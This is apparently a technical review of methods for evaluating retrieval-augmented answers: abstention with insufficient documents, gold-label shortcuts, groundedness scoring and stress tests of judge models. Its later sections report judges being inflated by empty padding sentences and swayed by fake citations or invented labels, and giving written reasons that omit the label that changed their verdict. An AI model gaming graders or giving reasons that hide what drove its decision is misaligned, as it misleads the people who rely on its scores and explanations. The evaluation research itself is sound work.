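The two percentages also appear to cover different questions. In the paper's charts, the closed-book results include every question, while the "insufficient" results include only questions whose documents the labeller judged insufficient, and those questions may be harder. On the human-labelled examples, the same model's rate with insufficient documents was 34.6%. The rise is good evidence that unhelpful documents can make a model less willing to abstain, but 56 points is a poor estimate of how much. A paired test would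 use the same questions with no documents and with insufficient ones.

Because the labeller needs no reference answer, a live system can use it to decide when to abstain. Abstaining whenever the documents were insufficient would lose many correct answers, since the stronger models were right in 35 to 62% of those cases. Some were yes-or-no questions that a model could guess, and in others the model combined one fact from the documents with what it had learned in training. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the label, from a smaller and cheaper labeller, with the model's confidence in its answer, and had the system abstain when the combined score fell below a chosen threshold. This raised accuracy on the answered questions by up to 10% compared with using confidence alone. Accuracy is only meaningful alongside coverage, the share of questions the system answered, because a system can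 usually raise its accuracy by answering fewer questions.

### Questions the documents only partly answer

Suppose the customer asks how long she has to return the shoes, whether postage is free and whether she will get a cash refund, but the documents cover only the time limit and postage. With a binary label, these documents count as insufficient. A reader that answers the first two questions and says it can't answer the third is right to do so, but the evaluator may count its reply as over-answering.

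*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) scores each part of a question separately. If the reference material covers a part, the model can answer it correctly, answer it correctly but add an unsupported claim, or refuse unnecessarily. If the material doesn't cover the part, the model can correctly refuse or make an unsupported claim. The pilot paired each of five three-part questions with six different selections of reference material, for a total of 30 cases, and ran each case five times.

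When the prompt only supplied the material, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the parts the material didn't cover, and Llama 3.1 8B about 90%. Adding one sentence that told them to answer only from the material and to say when it didn't cover something cut these rates to 0% and 6%. Llama then also declined to answer 7% of the parts the material did cover, up from almost none.

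The instruction worked far better here than in the tests by Chen and Miao and their colleagues, perhaps because the material differed. Mohammadi's readers received short notes written for the purpose, with the gaps at clear boundaries, while the other readers received retrieved or constructed documents that looked relevant but lacked a needed fact. Two small sets of results from different models can't prove this explanation, but an evaluator shouldn't assume that an instruction that works on tidy notes will work on search results.

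Most of the remaining errors were exaggerations. According to one document, most programmes require an English score of 6.5, but the reader's answer was that "the score needed is 6.5". An evaluator who checks only whether a part of the question was answered would miss this exaggeration.

An ordinary groundedness score is also unsuitable for scoring abstention. Ragas, for example, can count "I don't have that information" as an unsupported statement. In a hand-checked sample of 20 replies, it scored every reply below full marks, including five that Mohammadi had judged free of unsupported claims.

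Missing information sometimes justifies an answer. Suppose a customer asks whether a shop excludes slippers from returns, and its list of exclusions doesn't mention them. If the list is complete, the answer is no. If it gives only examples, the reader should say it can't tell. For *When Absence Is Evidence*, Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,500 pairs of cases that differ only in whether the evidence covers everything the question asks about. With a plain prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave an unjustified "no" in 40.8% of the incomplete cases and withheld a justified one in 11.8% of the complete cases. For Gemma-4-12B, the rates were 76.0% and 0.9%. An evaluator who treats every unmentioned fact as a reason to abstain will mark justified negative answers as errors.

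### When another document holds the answer

Testing on a real retriever's misses is more realistic than deleting documents, but someone has to decide which retrieved sets are insufficient. A convenient shortcut is to use the benchmark's existing gold labels. If the retriever returned no gold document, the evaluator treats the question as unanswerable from that set and expects the reader to abstain.

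*Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, published by Ivan Kochergin and Vasily Konovalov in October 2026, shows that this shortcut fails as retrievers improve. The shortcut assumes that the gold labels are complete, but annotators rarely read a whole collection. In one case, a user asked why glucose meters don't detect other sugars, and the retriever found a document explaining that the meter's enzyme reacts only with D-glucose. The benchmark marked this document as wrong, even though the gold document contained the same passage word for word.

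The researchers took 858 questions from 211 dialogues in RECOR, a conversational benchmark, and collected the top five documents from each of four retrievers. Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, compared each set with the reference answer and labelled the answer as fully, partly or not supported. In the table, ranking quality is nDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 for how near the top a retriever places the gold documents. Precision is the share of no-gold sets that lack the answer, excluding the partly supported ones.

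| Retriever | Ranking quality | Sets with no gold document | No-gold sets that contain the answer | Precision of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search on the latest question | .18 | 72% | 28% | .68 |
| Keyword search with the dialogue history | .44 | 35% | 45% | .44 |
| Several expanded keyword searches combined | .55 | 23% | 68% | .18 |
| The same, plus embedding search | .59 | 18% | 72% | .10 |

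With the combined keyword searches, 41% of the overlooked answers were in documents that the benchmark's creators had selected as plausible but wrong results for the same question. Another 19% were in the gold documents for another question in the dialogue, 14% were in near-copies of a gold document, and 13% were in a neighbouring chunk of the gold page.

**Why precision falls so far.** Much of the fall is a base-rate effect. Better retrievers leave fewer sets without the answer, so the shortcut's false alarms come to outnumber its correct detections. Let π be the share of sets that lack the answer, r the share of those that contain no gold document, and f the share of sufficient sets that contain no gold document. Then:

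Precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

For the weakest retriever, the published counts imply that r is about 0.97, f about 0.45 and π about one half. Out of 1,000 sets, the shortcut would flag 485 of the 500 insufficient ones and 225 of the 500 sufficient ones, for a precision of 485 / 710 = .68. If only 50 sets lacked the answer, close to the share for the strongest retriever, and r and f stayed the same, the shortcut would flag about 49 insufficient sets and 428 sufficient ones, and its precision would fall to .10.

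In reality, r and f changed too. For the strongest retriever they were about 0.30 and 0.15, so r was still about twice f and precision ended up at the same level. But the difference between them, which measures how well the shortcut separates the two kinds of set, fell from 0.52 to 0.15, so the shortcut became less informative as well as less precise.

Checking for a gold document also misses some sets that don't contain enough information to answer the question. With the combined keyword searches, 38 of the 68 sets that Phi-4 judged insufficient contained a gold document. A gold document may give only part of an answer, though Phi-4 may also have been too strict, since it rejected 59 of the 858 sets made up of all the gold documents for a question.

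**How the shortcut rewards wrong refusals.** The same retriever produced 163 no-gold sets that Phi-4 clearly labelled one way or the other. Of these, 133 contained the answer and 30 didn't. Two imaginary readers show the effect on the scores:

| Reader | Score under the shortcut | Score by what the documents contain |
|---|---|---|
| Declines all 163 | 100% | 18% |
| Answers the 133 correctly and declines the 30 | 18% | 100% |

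A developer who chose between them by the shortcut would pick the one that ignores useful documents. The same problem affects programs that predict whether documents are sufficient. Under the shortcut, the second retriever's score for its top document appeared to predict sufficiency better than any reader's confidence, by .73 to .63 (where .5 is chance). Under the content labels, one reader's confidence did best, at .74. The retriever's score is good at predicting whether the search found a gold document, which is all the shortcut records.

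Replacing the shortcut with Phi-4's labels changed the direction or statistical significance of 75 of 258 comparisons between systems, including 13 that changed direction. Using another model instead of Phi-4 as the labeller changed the statistical significance of 25 comparisons and the direction of none.

### Checking the content labels

Phi-4's labels may be wrong. Better retrievers return more documents on the right topic, so a judge that accepts such documents too readily would produce the same pattern. Kochergin and Konovalov therefore checked the labels in several ways.

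One check that needs no judge counted the no-gold sets containing a near-verbatim copy of a gold document, which the shortcut misses only because the copy has a different identifier. The share was 1.6% for the weakest retriever, 16.4% for the combined keyword searches and 9.5% for the strongest retriever. The check proves that the shortcut makes such errors, but it finds only a small part of them.

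The shortcut's precision also declined under other judges' labels, but by different amounts. With Qwen3-14B's labels, it was .84 for the weakest retriever and .21 for the strongest. Claude Opus 5.5 labelled 250 sets without being told which retriever had produced them or whether they contained a gold document, and its labels gave .70 and .21. Four smaller judges were more lenient, but their labels also showed a decline. The decline is therefore well supported, but the figure of .10 for the strongest retriever comes from one judge, and .21 is just as defensible.

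The researchers also gave the judges documents retrieved for a different dialogue, which should almost never contain the answer. Qwen3-14B accepted none of the 858 sets and Phi-4 accepted 4.1%, while the smaller judges accepted between 6.8% and 30.7%. After correcting for Phi-4's errors on these sets, the share of the strongest retriever's no-gold sets that contain the answer falls only from 72% to 70%. But documents from another dialogue are easy to reject, so the judges may still be too lenient towards documents about the right question.

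A reader's answers provide more direct evidence. Across the three retrievers tested, Qwen3-4B correctly answered 62 to 67% of the questions whose no-gold sets Phi-4 had labeled sufficient, and 23 to 30% of those whose sets it had labeled insufficient. Without documents, Qwen3-4B answered 1% of the first group correctly, but it declined almost every time, as instructed, so this run doesn't show how many it could have answered from memory. The accuracy gap between the two groups is better evidence that Phi-4's labels reflect a real difference in the documents.

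To compare Phi-4's judgments with people's, the researchers used MTRAG, a conversational benchmark whose annotators had marked passages as relevant or not. Phi-4 accepted 59% of the passages the annotators marked relevant and 8% of those they rejected. On MTRAG, the shortcut's precision fell from .72 with the weakest retriever to .50 with the two strongest. The decline is smaller than on RECOR, but it shows that the problem isn't confined to a benchmark with deliberately misleading documents.

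The judges' findings remain somewhat uncertain because every judge saw the reference answer, which may have made related passages look more complete than they were, and no person had checked most of the passages in which the judges found overlooked answers. Counting partly supported answers as insufficient also changes the results, raising the shortcut's precision on RECOR to .72 for the weakest retriever and .28 for the strongest.

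Kochergin and Konovalov recommend labelling each retrieved set by its content, with judges from more than one model family. An evaluator who can't do that can hand-check a sample of no-gold sets for each retriever and publish the shortcut's precision with the abstention scores. Each retriever needs its own sample because a check on a weak retriever is little evidence about a strong one.

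## Methods for grading factual grounding

Once an evaluator knows what the documents contain, the next step is to check whether the reader's answer follows from them. A judge can grade the whole answer with one prompt or check it claim by claim, and a small model trained for this task can replace the judge.

Suppose the shop's returns page reads: "You can return unworn shoes within 30 days of delivery. Return postage is free. We refund the original card within 14 days." The reader tells the customer: "You can return the shoes within 30 days of delivery if they're unworn. Return postage is free, and you'll get your refund within 5 days." Everything in the answer matches the page except the 5 days.

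### One prompt for the whole answer

The simplest method gives a language model the documents and the answer, and asks whether the documents support the answer. LlamaIndex's *Faithfullness*, a documentation page for a toolkit used to build RAG systems, describes an evaluator that considers only the response and the retrieved text. Without the question, the evaluator has little information for judging a very short answer. Suppose a customer asks about shoes, and the reader replies "14 days", a figure from the retrieved page on electrical goods. The figure is in the documents, and nothing in the evaluator's input shows that the question was about shoes.

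A strict judge should fail the example because of the refund time, but the right score on a scale of 0 to 10 is unclear. The scoring prompt that Es and colleagues compared with their own method states only that unsupported claims "should be penalized", so a judge could defend a 3 or an 8.

Judges that read a long answer all at once can miss a single wrong detail. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) describe a checker they sell, which asks two or three models about each part of a text and combines their answers. On news summaries of several sentences, one of those models caught 21 of 57 unsupported summaries when it judged each summary as a whole, while the full system caught 33. But a stronger general-purpose model, also asked one question per summary, scored within about two points of the full system on a sample, so the weakness depends heavily on the judge.

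A judge model can also give different verdicts on the same prompt. *Rating Roulette* (2025) asked each judge three times whether documents supported their summaries. It measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported summaries a judge accepts and the share of unsupported ones it rejects. Taking a majority vote over the three runs raised balanced accuracy from 59.1% to 61.4% for Llama 3.1 and from 69.8% to 72.3% for DeepSeek-R1.

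Examples in the prompt help too. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, added nine worked examples to a judging prompt, and 11 of 12 models improved.

### Splitting the answer into claims

The faithfulness score that Es and colleagues introduced in Ragas takes the question, the answer and the retrieved documents. It has three steps:

1. A model receives the question and answer, with an instruction to "create one or more statements from each sentence".
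2. A model receives the documents and the list of statements. For each statement it writes a short explanation, then a yes or no.
3. A program divides the number of supported statements, |V|, by the total number, |S|.

F = |V| / |S|

The current documentation page, Ragas' *Faithfulness*, has the same steps. The example answer contains four claims:

| Claim | Does the page support it? |
|---|---|
| The customer can return the shoes within 30 days of delivery | Yes |
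| The shoes must be unworn | Yes |
| Return postage is free | Yes |
| The refund arrives within 5 days | No |

The score is 3 / 4 = 0.75, and the list shows the evaluator which claim failed. But the original instruction doesn't define how much a statement should contain, and other ways of splitting the same answer give very different scores:

| How the model splits the answer | Claims | Supported | Score |
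|---|---|---|---|
| One claim for the whole answer | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One per sentence | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| One per fact, as above | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Finer, with "the limit runs from delivery" and "the customer will get a refund" as separate claims | 6 | 5 | 0.83 |
| Main points only, leaving out the refund | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |

An evaluator should therefore use the same splitting model and prompt in the clean run and the run with an injected failure. Even then, an answer with one invented claim scores 0.75 if it has four claims and 0.90 if it has ten, so a failure that leads the reader to make more claims can look like an improvement. The score also weights every claim equally. If the reader had invented the time limit and got the refund right, the score would still be 0.75, though the customer would be much worse off.

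Counting the answers with at least one unsupported claim avoids the dilution but magnifies the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims, and its mistakes are independent, it will fail 19% of fully supported answers with four claims and 40% of those with ten. Hobbs and Hinson's system, which accepts a text only if all its parts hold, is similarly strict. It accepted 71% of the supported claims from Wikipedia, while one of its models accepted 88% when it judged each claim whole.

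The evidence on whether splitting an answer into parts improves grading accuracy is mixed. Es and colleagues, using GPT-3.5 as judge, found that checking statements separately worked far better than a single score. *MiniCheck* (2024) found almost no benefit for GPT-4, whose balanced accuracy rose by 0.3 points while the cost doubled. This difference may be due to the texts, since most of the claims in *MiniCheck* were single sentences, which leave little to split. Hobbs and Hinson's system read news summaries one sentence at a time. Splitting accounted for eight of the 15 cases that their system got right and the single model got wrong. Splitting is therefore probably unnecessary for a one-sentence answer.

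### Comparing the claims with a reference

A second Ragas score, factual correctness, replaces the documents with a reference answer. A model splits both the answer and the reference into claims and checks which ones match. Ragas' *Factual Correctness* defines three counts:

- True positives (TP) are claims in the answer that the reference also contains.
- False positives (FP) are claims in the answer that the reference does not contain.
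- False negatives (FN) are claims in the reference that the answer does not contain.

Precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × Precision × Recall / (Precision + Recall)

If the reference contains all five facts from the returns page (the 30 days, the unworn condition, the free postage, the refund within 14 days and the refund to the original card), three of the answer's four claims match it, and the answer omits two facts, the 14 days and the card. Precision is 3 / 4 = 0.75, recall is 3 / 5 = 0.60, and F1 is 0.67. The refund time counts against the answer twice, lowering precision because 5 days isn't in the reference and recall because 14 days isn't in the answer.

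The name "false positive" is misleading, because a true claim counts as one if the reference leaves it out. Many question-answering tests have references only a few words long. If the reference were only "30 days from delivery", the example would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.25 and an F1 of 0.40, and removing the error about the refund would raise the F1 only to 0.50. Recall is more useful with short references, although it ignores any false claims the reader adds.

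Users can set how finely the model here divides a sentence (atomicity) and how much of the content the claims must include (coverage). In the documentation's example of low coverage, a sentence calling Charles Babbage a mathematician, philosopher, inventor and mechanical engineer yields only the claims that he was a mathematician and an inventor. Low coverage is a poor choice for a stress test, because the omitted detail may be the error.

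### Small entailment models

An entailment model takes a document and a claim and estimates how likely the document is to support the claim. *MiniCheck* introduced a family of these models. The best of them, MiniCheck-FT5, has 770 million parameters, which is small enough for evaluators to run cheaply on their own hardware.

Its training data came from two procedures. In the first, GPT-3.5 split a human-written claim into facts, and GPT-4 wrote two sentences for each fact that supported it only in combination. For the shop, these could be "Shoes have the same return limit as clothing" and "Customers can return clothing for 30 days." GPT-4 then wrote one document with both sentences and others with one of them missing. The first document supports the claim and the others generally don't, so the model has to learn to combine sentences instead of looking for matching words. In the second procedure,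 GPT-4 summarised parts of human-written documents, and the researchers deleted sentences one at a time to find which ones each summary needed. The two procedures produced 14,000 examples, and the researchers added 21,000 from an existing entailment dataset.

To grade an answer, the evaluator runs the model on every sentence c_i with every document D_j. A score above 0.5 counts as supported, and a sentence passes if at least one document supports it:

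Verdict(c_i) = max_j M(D_j, c_i)

In the example, the first sentence should pass and the second should fail because of the 5 days, so half the answer counts as grounded. If a language model first splits the answer into its four claims, the entailment model can check those instead, and the score would be 0.75. Ragas offers a version of faithfulness that uses a small classifier from the company Vectara to check the claims. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues built a similar version of factual correctness from open models in *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026), and it ranked answers with planted errors about as well as the original did.

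The max rule can fail in two ways. A claim that needs one fact from each of two documents fails against both, unless the evaluator joins the documents. If one page gives 30 days and another gives 60, both answers pass, so the score can't show whether the reader detected the conflict.

A grader can also match a sentence to the wrong document when the sentence is taken out of context. In an answer about shoes, "You have 14 days to return them" could match a page on electrical goods, because the sentence doesn't contain the word "shoes". *MiniCheck* tested a step in which GPT-4 rewrote such sentences to stand alone. This didn't improve accuracy on its benchmark, but the documents there were usually about the right subject already. Rewriting is worth testing again with distractors, which deliberately add text about the wrong subject.

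MiniCheck outputs verdicts without explanations, and it doesn't distinguish claims that contradict the document from claims the document doesn't mention. In *HalluGuard*, Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model that also writes a justification citing the document, which makes errors easier to check by hand.

### How each tool scores a refusal

A refusal such as "The documents don't give a time limit" makes no claim about returns, and none of the methods handles it well by default:

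- A single prompt needs an explicit rule. Without one, a judge could pass the reply because it invents nothing, or fail it because no document supports it.
- Ragas faithfulness can treat the refusal as an unsupported statement, as Mohammadi found. If the model extracts no statements, the formula becomes 0 / 0. A user named 13416157913 (2024), in *Hello,calculate faithfulness Error*, reported a run that failed with the message "No statements were generated from the answer". Later versions may behave differently.
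- Factual correctness gives a recall of 0, because the refusal contains none of the facts in the reference. The refusal can score well only if the reference is itself a refusal.
- An entailment model returns a score for the sentence as for any other. Documents rarely state what they leave out, so the likely verdict is "unsupported".

The practical solution is to identify refusals before grading and use them to calculate the over-answering and over-refusal rates instead.

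### Matching the method to the failure

In the table, the correct limit is 30 days and the reference contains only that fact.

| Injected failure | Reader's reply | Graded against the documents | Graded against the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distractor added | "14 days", from the page on electrical goods | Should fail, but may pass if the claim doesn't mention shoes | Fails |
| False document | "60 days", from the outdated page | Passes | Fails |
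| Conflicting documents | "60 days", with no mention of the page that gives 30 | Passes | Fails |
| Answer missing | "45 days", invented | Fails | Fails |
| Answer missing | "30 days", from memory | Fails | Passes |
| None | "30 days", plus an invented refund time | Fails the refund time | Passes on recall, loses precision |

A groundedness score measures whether the retrieved documents support an answer, so an answer that repeats an error from those documents can still score well. Tests that use false documents therefore need a reference answer, which the evaluator must write from a source unaffected by the injected error.

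For missing answers, groundedness is more useful because it distinguishes an invented limit from a refusal and detects a correct answer given from memory. The evaluator can then use the reference to tell the last two rows for missing answers apart. The evaluator also needs a reference for distractors, because checkers can make the same mistake as the reader. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) analysed a checker's errors on a large collection of claims and found that the most common error was accepting a claim because it shared words with the document.

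### LLM-AggreFact and the current ranking

That collection, LLM-AggreFact, is the main public benchmark for groundedness checkers. It combines 11 datasets in which people labelled whether a document supports a claim. The test set has 29,320 claims from news and meeting summaries, search-engine answers, Wikipedia and other sources. According to LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, more than half come from RAGTruth, a dataset of retrieval-augmented answers that the maintainers added after the original release. Most of the claims are unedited model output, so their errors arose naturally.

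The benchmark calculates balanced accuracy for each dataset and averages the 11 results. With "positive" now meaning supported:

Balanced accuracy = ½ × (TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP))

People labelled 92% of the RAGTruth claims as supported. A checker that passed all of them would therefore have an accuracy of 92% but a balanced accuracy of 50%.

| Checker | Kind | Listed in | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
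| GauntletScore | Two or three models combined | November 2026 | 79.5 |
| nimble-v4-max | Decision model, 27 billion parameters | November 2026 | 79.5 |
| Clef | Decision model, 27 billion | November 2026 | 79.0 |
| nimble-v4 | Decision model, 9 billion | November 2026 | 77.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | General model | October 2025 | 77.6 |
| MiniCheck-7B | Trained checker, 7 billion | October 2025 | 77.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General model | October 2025 | 77.2 |
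| GPT-4o | General model | October 2025 | 75.9 |

The 2026 rows are from Hobbs and Hinson, and the 2025 rows are from Bergeron and colleagues. Decision models, which answer closed questions with a probability instead of writing text, hold the top five places on the public leaderboard. Progress has been slow. In 2024, *MiniCheck* reported 74.7 for its small model and 75.3 for GPT-4 on the original ten datasets. *Bespoke MiniCheck*, Bespoke Labs' page for its 7-billion-parameter model, still ranks the model first at 77.4, but at least six systems have passed it.

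A current frontier model is about as accurate as these checkers. Hobbs and Hinson tested an unnamed one on 2,992 of the claims. With a single prompt it scored 79.6, against 80.0 for their full system, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The models made different mistakes, however. The frontier model accepted 80% of supported claims and rejected 80% of unsupported ones, while one of the two cheaper decision models accepted 90% and rejected 68%.

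These error rates matter more to a stress test than the ranking does. On RAGTruth, GauntletScore caught 91% of the unsupported claims but wrongly rejected 15% of the supported ones. Because supported claims are much more common, only a third of the about 3,400 claims it flagged were real errors. An evaluator who accepted its verdicts without checking them would report that 21% of claims were unsupported, compared with 8% in the human labels. With the cheaper model, which had lower balanced accuracy on this dataset, the evaluator would report 13%.

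The ranking of the top methods means little, because GauntletScore's 0.06-point lead over nimble-v4-max is smaller than the effect of grading a single summary differently. Only 57 of the benchmark's CNN news summaries are unsupported, and every dataset has equal weight, so each of the 57 accounts for 0.08 points of the final average.

The labels are also uncertain. Seo and colleagues sampled 1,749 claims, most of them from LLM-AggreFact, and found that 7% had the wrong label and 9% were ambiguous. After they corrected or removed these, MiniCheck-7B fell from second to fifth of nine models. The number of unsupported summaries in their CNN sample fell from 47 to 21, which casts doubt on the dataset where GauntletScore has its largest lead. The researchers rechecked only claims where at least one of four large models disagreed with the human label, so the corrections may favour models that judge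 like those four.

### What the methods cost

Suppose an answer has two sentences and four claims, and the retriever returned five chunks. A whole-answer prompt takes one call to a language model. The original Ragas faithfulness score takes two, but the call that splits the answer into claims contains no documents, so it adds little text. Checking each claim in its own call would send the documents four times. MiniCheck needs ten checks for the sentences or 20 for the claims. Bespoke Labs reports about 200 milliseconds per check on one graphics processor, so ten checks in sequence would take about two seconds.

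In 2024, *MiniCheck* reported that checking 13,000 claims cost $107 with GPT-4 and $0.24 with its own small model, a ratio of more than 400. Those prices are out of date and the best checkers are now much larger, but the price gap is still wide. Hobbs and Hinson cite RAIM, a 2026 system that combines ten small judges. It costs about 1/64 as much as a frontier judge, and its balanced accuracy is 2.9 points lower.

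A judge's price is also a poor guide to its quality. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compared eight judges at different prices on 624 pairs of claims and sources. No judge was best at assessing both whether the source was relevant and whether it supported the claim.

Another way to save money is to send a claim to an expensive judge only when a cheap one is unsure. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) tested this on 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact, and Hobbs and Hinson report that it changed the cost more than the accuracy. The saving depends on how often the cheap judge is confident. In GauntletScore, two inexpensive models settled 20% of the claims and were right on 98.7% of those, but the frontier model still had to check the other 80%.

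## Testing the judge with planted errors and manipulated answers

An evaluator can test a judge the same way they test a reader, by changing one thing and watching the result. Suppose a correct answer is "You can return the shoes within 30 days, and return postage is free." Changing "30" to "60" should lower the score, but rewording the sentence without changing its meaning should leave the score the same.

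The test needs two rates, because a judge that objects to everything will catch every planted error:

Detection rate = faulty answers flagged / all faulty answers

False-alarm rate = correct answers flagged / all correct answers

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) uses both planted errors and manipulated answers, and also counts how often judges miss the errors with the greatest potential for harm. This count is worth copying because a judge that catches wrong postcodes but misses wrong drug doses could still score well on average.

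### Five levels of error

Gharsallah and colleagues tested whether scores fall in step with the amount of error. Their preprint is from September 2026, but they first published the experiments in 2025. They took 100 questions that people had typed into Google, each with a paragraph-long reference answer, and made five versions of every answer:

1. A language model reworded the reference without changing its meaning, which gave level A0.
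2. A program picked out the facts in the text, such as names and quantities, and dropped any that also appeared in the question.
3. A model ranked the remaining facts by importance. The pipeline kept roughly the top 80% and divided them into four groups, each with a mix of major and minor facts.
4. A model replaced the facts with plausible false ones, one group at a time. Level A1 has errors from one group and A4 has errors from all four.

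One reference answer gives July 4, 1776 as the date of the Declaration of Independence. The A1 version changes the date to August 5, 1776, and the A2 version changes it to August 5, 1781. The A4 version describes the colonies as no longer under "Spanish rule".

The score should fall at every level, so a perfect judge has a Kendall's tau of −1. Five answers form ten pairs, and each pair in the wrong order raises tau by 0.2. If there are no ties, an average of −0.80 means about one wrong pair per question, and −0.95 means about one wrong pair in every four questions.

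| Method | Model | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt with the reference | Prometheus 2 7B | −0.70 |
| Single prompt with the reference | Qwen2.5 7B | −0.72 |
| Single prompt with the reference | Mistral Small 3.1 24B | −0.76 |
| Single prompt with the reference | Gemma 3 4B | −0.79 |
| Single prompt with the reference | Phi-4 14B | −0.81 |
| Single prompt with the reference | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.86 |
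| Ragas factual correctness | GPT-4o mini | −0.95 |
| Claims checked by an entailment model | Gemma 3 12B | −0.96 |
| Claims checked by an entailment model | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.94 |

The claim-based methods did better. The fairest comparison is between the two rows for Llama 3.3 70B, whose 95% confidence intervals don't overlap (−0.88 to −0.84 with a single prompt and −0.96 to −0.92 with claims). In the claim-based version, though, Llama only split the answers into claims, and a separate entailment model gave the verdicts.

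The design also favours claim-based scores, because the pipeline plants errors fact by fact and these methods count facts. The Ragas score fell from 1 to about 0.2 across the levels, which is close to the share of facts the pipeline leaves unchanged. A single-prompt judge may instead consider which facts matter. In the example, the question was who the United States won its independence from. Levels A1 to A3 have wrong dates but still contain the right answer, Britain, and only A4 gets it wrong. It would be reasonable for a judge to give A1, A2 and A3 the same mark, but it would then fail to order three of the ten pairs.

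All six single-prompt judges were small or older open models, so the ranking may not hold for current frontier judges. In Hobbs and Hinson's test, the single-prompt frontier judge roughly matched their multi-model checker, which is a reason to doubt that claim-based methods still have a large advantage.

The quality of the planted errors also matters. Two evaluators compared 80 of the falsified answers with versions written by a human expert, without knowing which was which. In 82.5% of cases they had no shared or clear preference, but their agreement was very low (a kappa of 0.11). BUMP, an earlier test with 889 hand-edited summaries, used only human-written errors because model-written ones had turned out to be systematically different. A judge that catches planted errors may therefore still miss the errors a real reader makes.

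### Stronger judges and false alarms

In 2024, Doddapaneni and colleagues published FBI, a set of 2,400 answers with planted faults of 22 kinds, covering factual accuracy and three other abilities. According to Gharsallah and colleagues, the judges of that time missed the drop in quality in more than half of cases on average, and did better when given a reference answer.

A newer test shows the opposite problem, with judges flagging correct answers as faulty. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) planted faults involving outdated documents and included matched correct answers for comparison. In one condition, seven judges also received a status line about the documents. Qwen2.5 7B flagged 2 of the 42 correct answers, Qwen2.5 32B flagged 23, and Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest of the seven, flagged 37. At that last rate, even a judge that caught every planted fault would flag faulty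 answers only 12 percentage points more often than correct ones.

Of Opus 4.5's 55 objections to the correct answers, 44 were not about whether a document was still valid, though some may have been fair criticisms of other details. If the same kind of objection appeared on a faulty answer, it would count as a successful detection in a simple tally of flags. The paper therefore counts a detection only if the judge gives the right reason, and subtracts the false alarms.

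Without correct answers as controls, an evaluator can't tell whether a judge is better at detecting errors or just stricter. Mohammadi rescored the same responses after replacing a Claude Haiku 4.5 judge with Claude Sonnet 5.5. The new judge flagged many more unsupported additions in the answers of both models under test, and how the two models compared depended on the judge.

Evaluators increasingly use a model to check the planted errors too. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), GPT-5.6 checked whether each error planted in a medical answer was of the intended type, could affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment, and fitted the surrounding text. This makes large tests practical, but it could remove errors that GPT-5.6 fails to recognise, which would make similar judges look better than they are. The pipeline also includes clinician review, which reduces this risk.

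### Changing the wording and keeping the facts

The reverse test changes the presentation of an answer without changing its facts. Gharsallah and colleagues report that Ramprasad and Wallace (2025) could raise the scores from two entailment models, MiniCheck and AlignScore, by adding empty sentences with phrases such as "the document discusses". Prompted language models were comparatively robust to this padding. The same review cites Godbole and Jia's *Verify with Caution* (2025), on the pitfalls of relying on imperfect factuality metrics.

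Padding also dilutes errors in any score that averages over sentences, just as extra claims do. If one of an answer's two sentences is false, adding "The page describes the shop's returns policy" raises its score from 0.50 to 0.67.

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, check for such padding by running the entailment model on a sentence again with the question in place of the documents. If a sentence like "The song was released" passes with only a question about that song, it needed no evidence, and its support does not show how well the answer uses the documents. Before any further training, about 21% of the sentences that Qwen3.5-9B wrote for one set of questions passed with the question alone.

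Presentation can still sway current frontier judges when they choose between two answers. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested them on four sets of altered answers from an earlier project, CALM. Adding fake citations changed about 30% of the verdicts of every judge that writes out its response, including Claude Opus with extended thinking. Rewriting an answer in a different emotional tone could have a larger effect. GPT-5.6 without reasoning kept only 9% of its verdicts when the rewritten answer was angry, and Opus kept 42% when it was sad. These figures barely changed when the analysis included only rewrites that two models had judged to have the same content as the original.

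A judge asked for the better of two answers can reasonably mark down an angry reply to a customer, even if every fact in it is right, so the effect of tone isn't necessarily a grading error. The effect of citations is more worrying for RAG, because citations are supposed to help the user check the answer. But judges can change their verdicts when they see the same input twice, so part of the 30% may be random variation. Running the judge again on unchanged answers would measure that part.

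The same paper shows how much the result depends on the test. On EvalBiasBench, a set of 80 hand-written pairs, GPT-5.6 and Opus chose correctly 96 to 98% of the time, while the cheaper Claude Haiku did so 76% of the time. Anyone who ran only this test would have concluded that the two frontier judges were almost immune to bias.

### Labels that change the verdict

Information outside the answer can also affect the verdict. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) gave six judges 100 pairs of answers to factual questions from the Reddit forum ELI5, and 100 pairs of stories. Below each pair they added invented labels, such as "Response 1 was written recently (in 2025)" for one response and a 1950 date for the other. They then swapped the labels and asked the judges again.

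The verdict shift is the difference between how often the judge picks the first answer under the two labellings. GPT-4o's shift of 30 points for dates would arise, for example, if it chose the first answer 65% of the time with the 2025 label and 35% with the 1950 label. The researchers also counted how often the judge's written reasons mentioned the label. These are some of the results for the factual questions:

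| Labels | Judge | Verdict shift | Reasons that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 or 1950 | GPT-4o | 30 points | 0% |
| 2025 or 1950 | Llama 3 70B | 37 points | 0% |
| 2025 or 1950 | Gemma 3 27B | 37 points | 46% |
| Educated or uneducated author | Llama 3 70B | 36 points | 7% |
| Human or language model | GPT-4o | 6 points | 0% |
| Black or white author | Qwen3-235B | −3 points | 46% |

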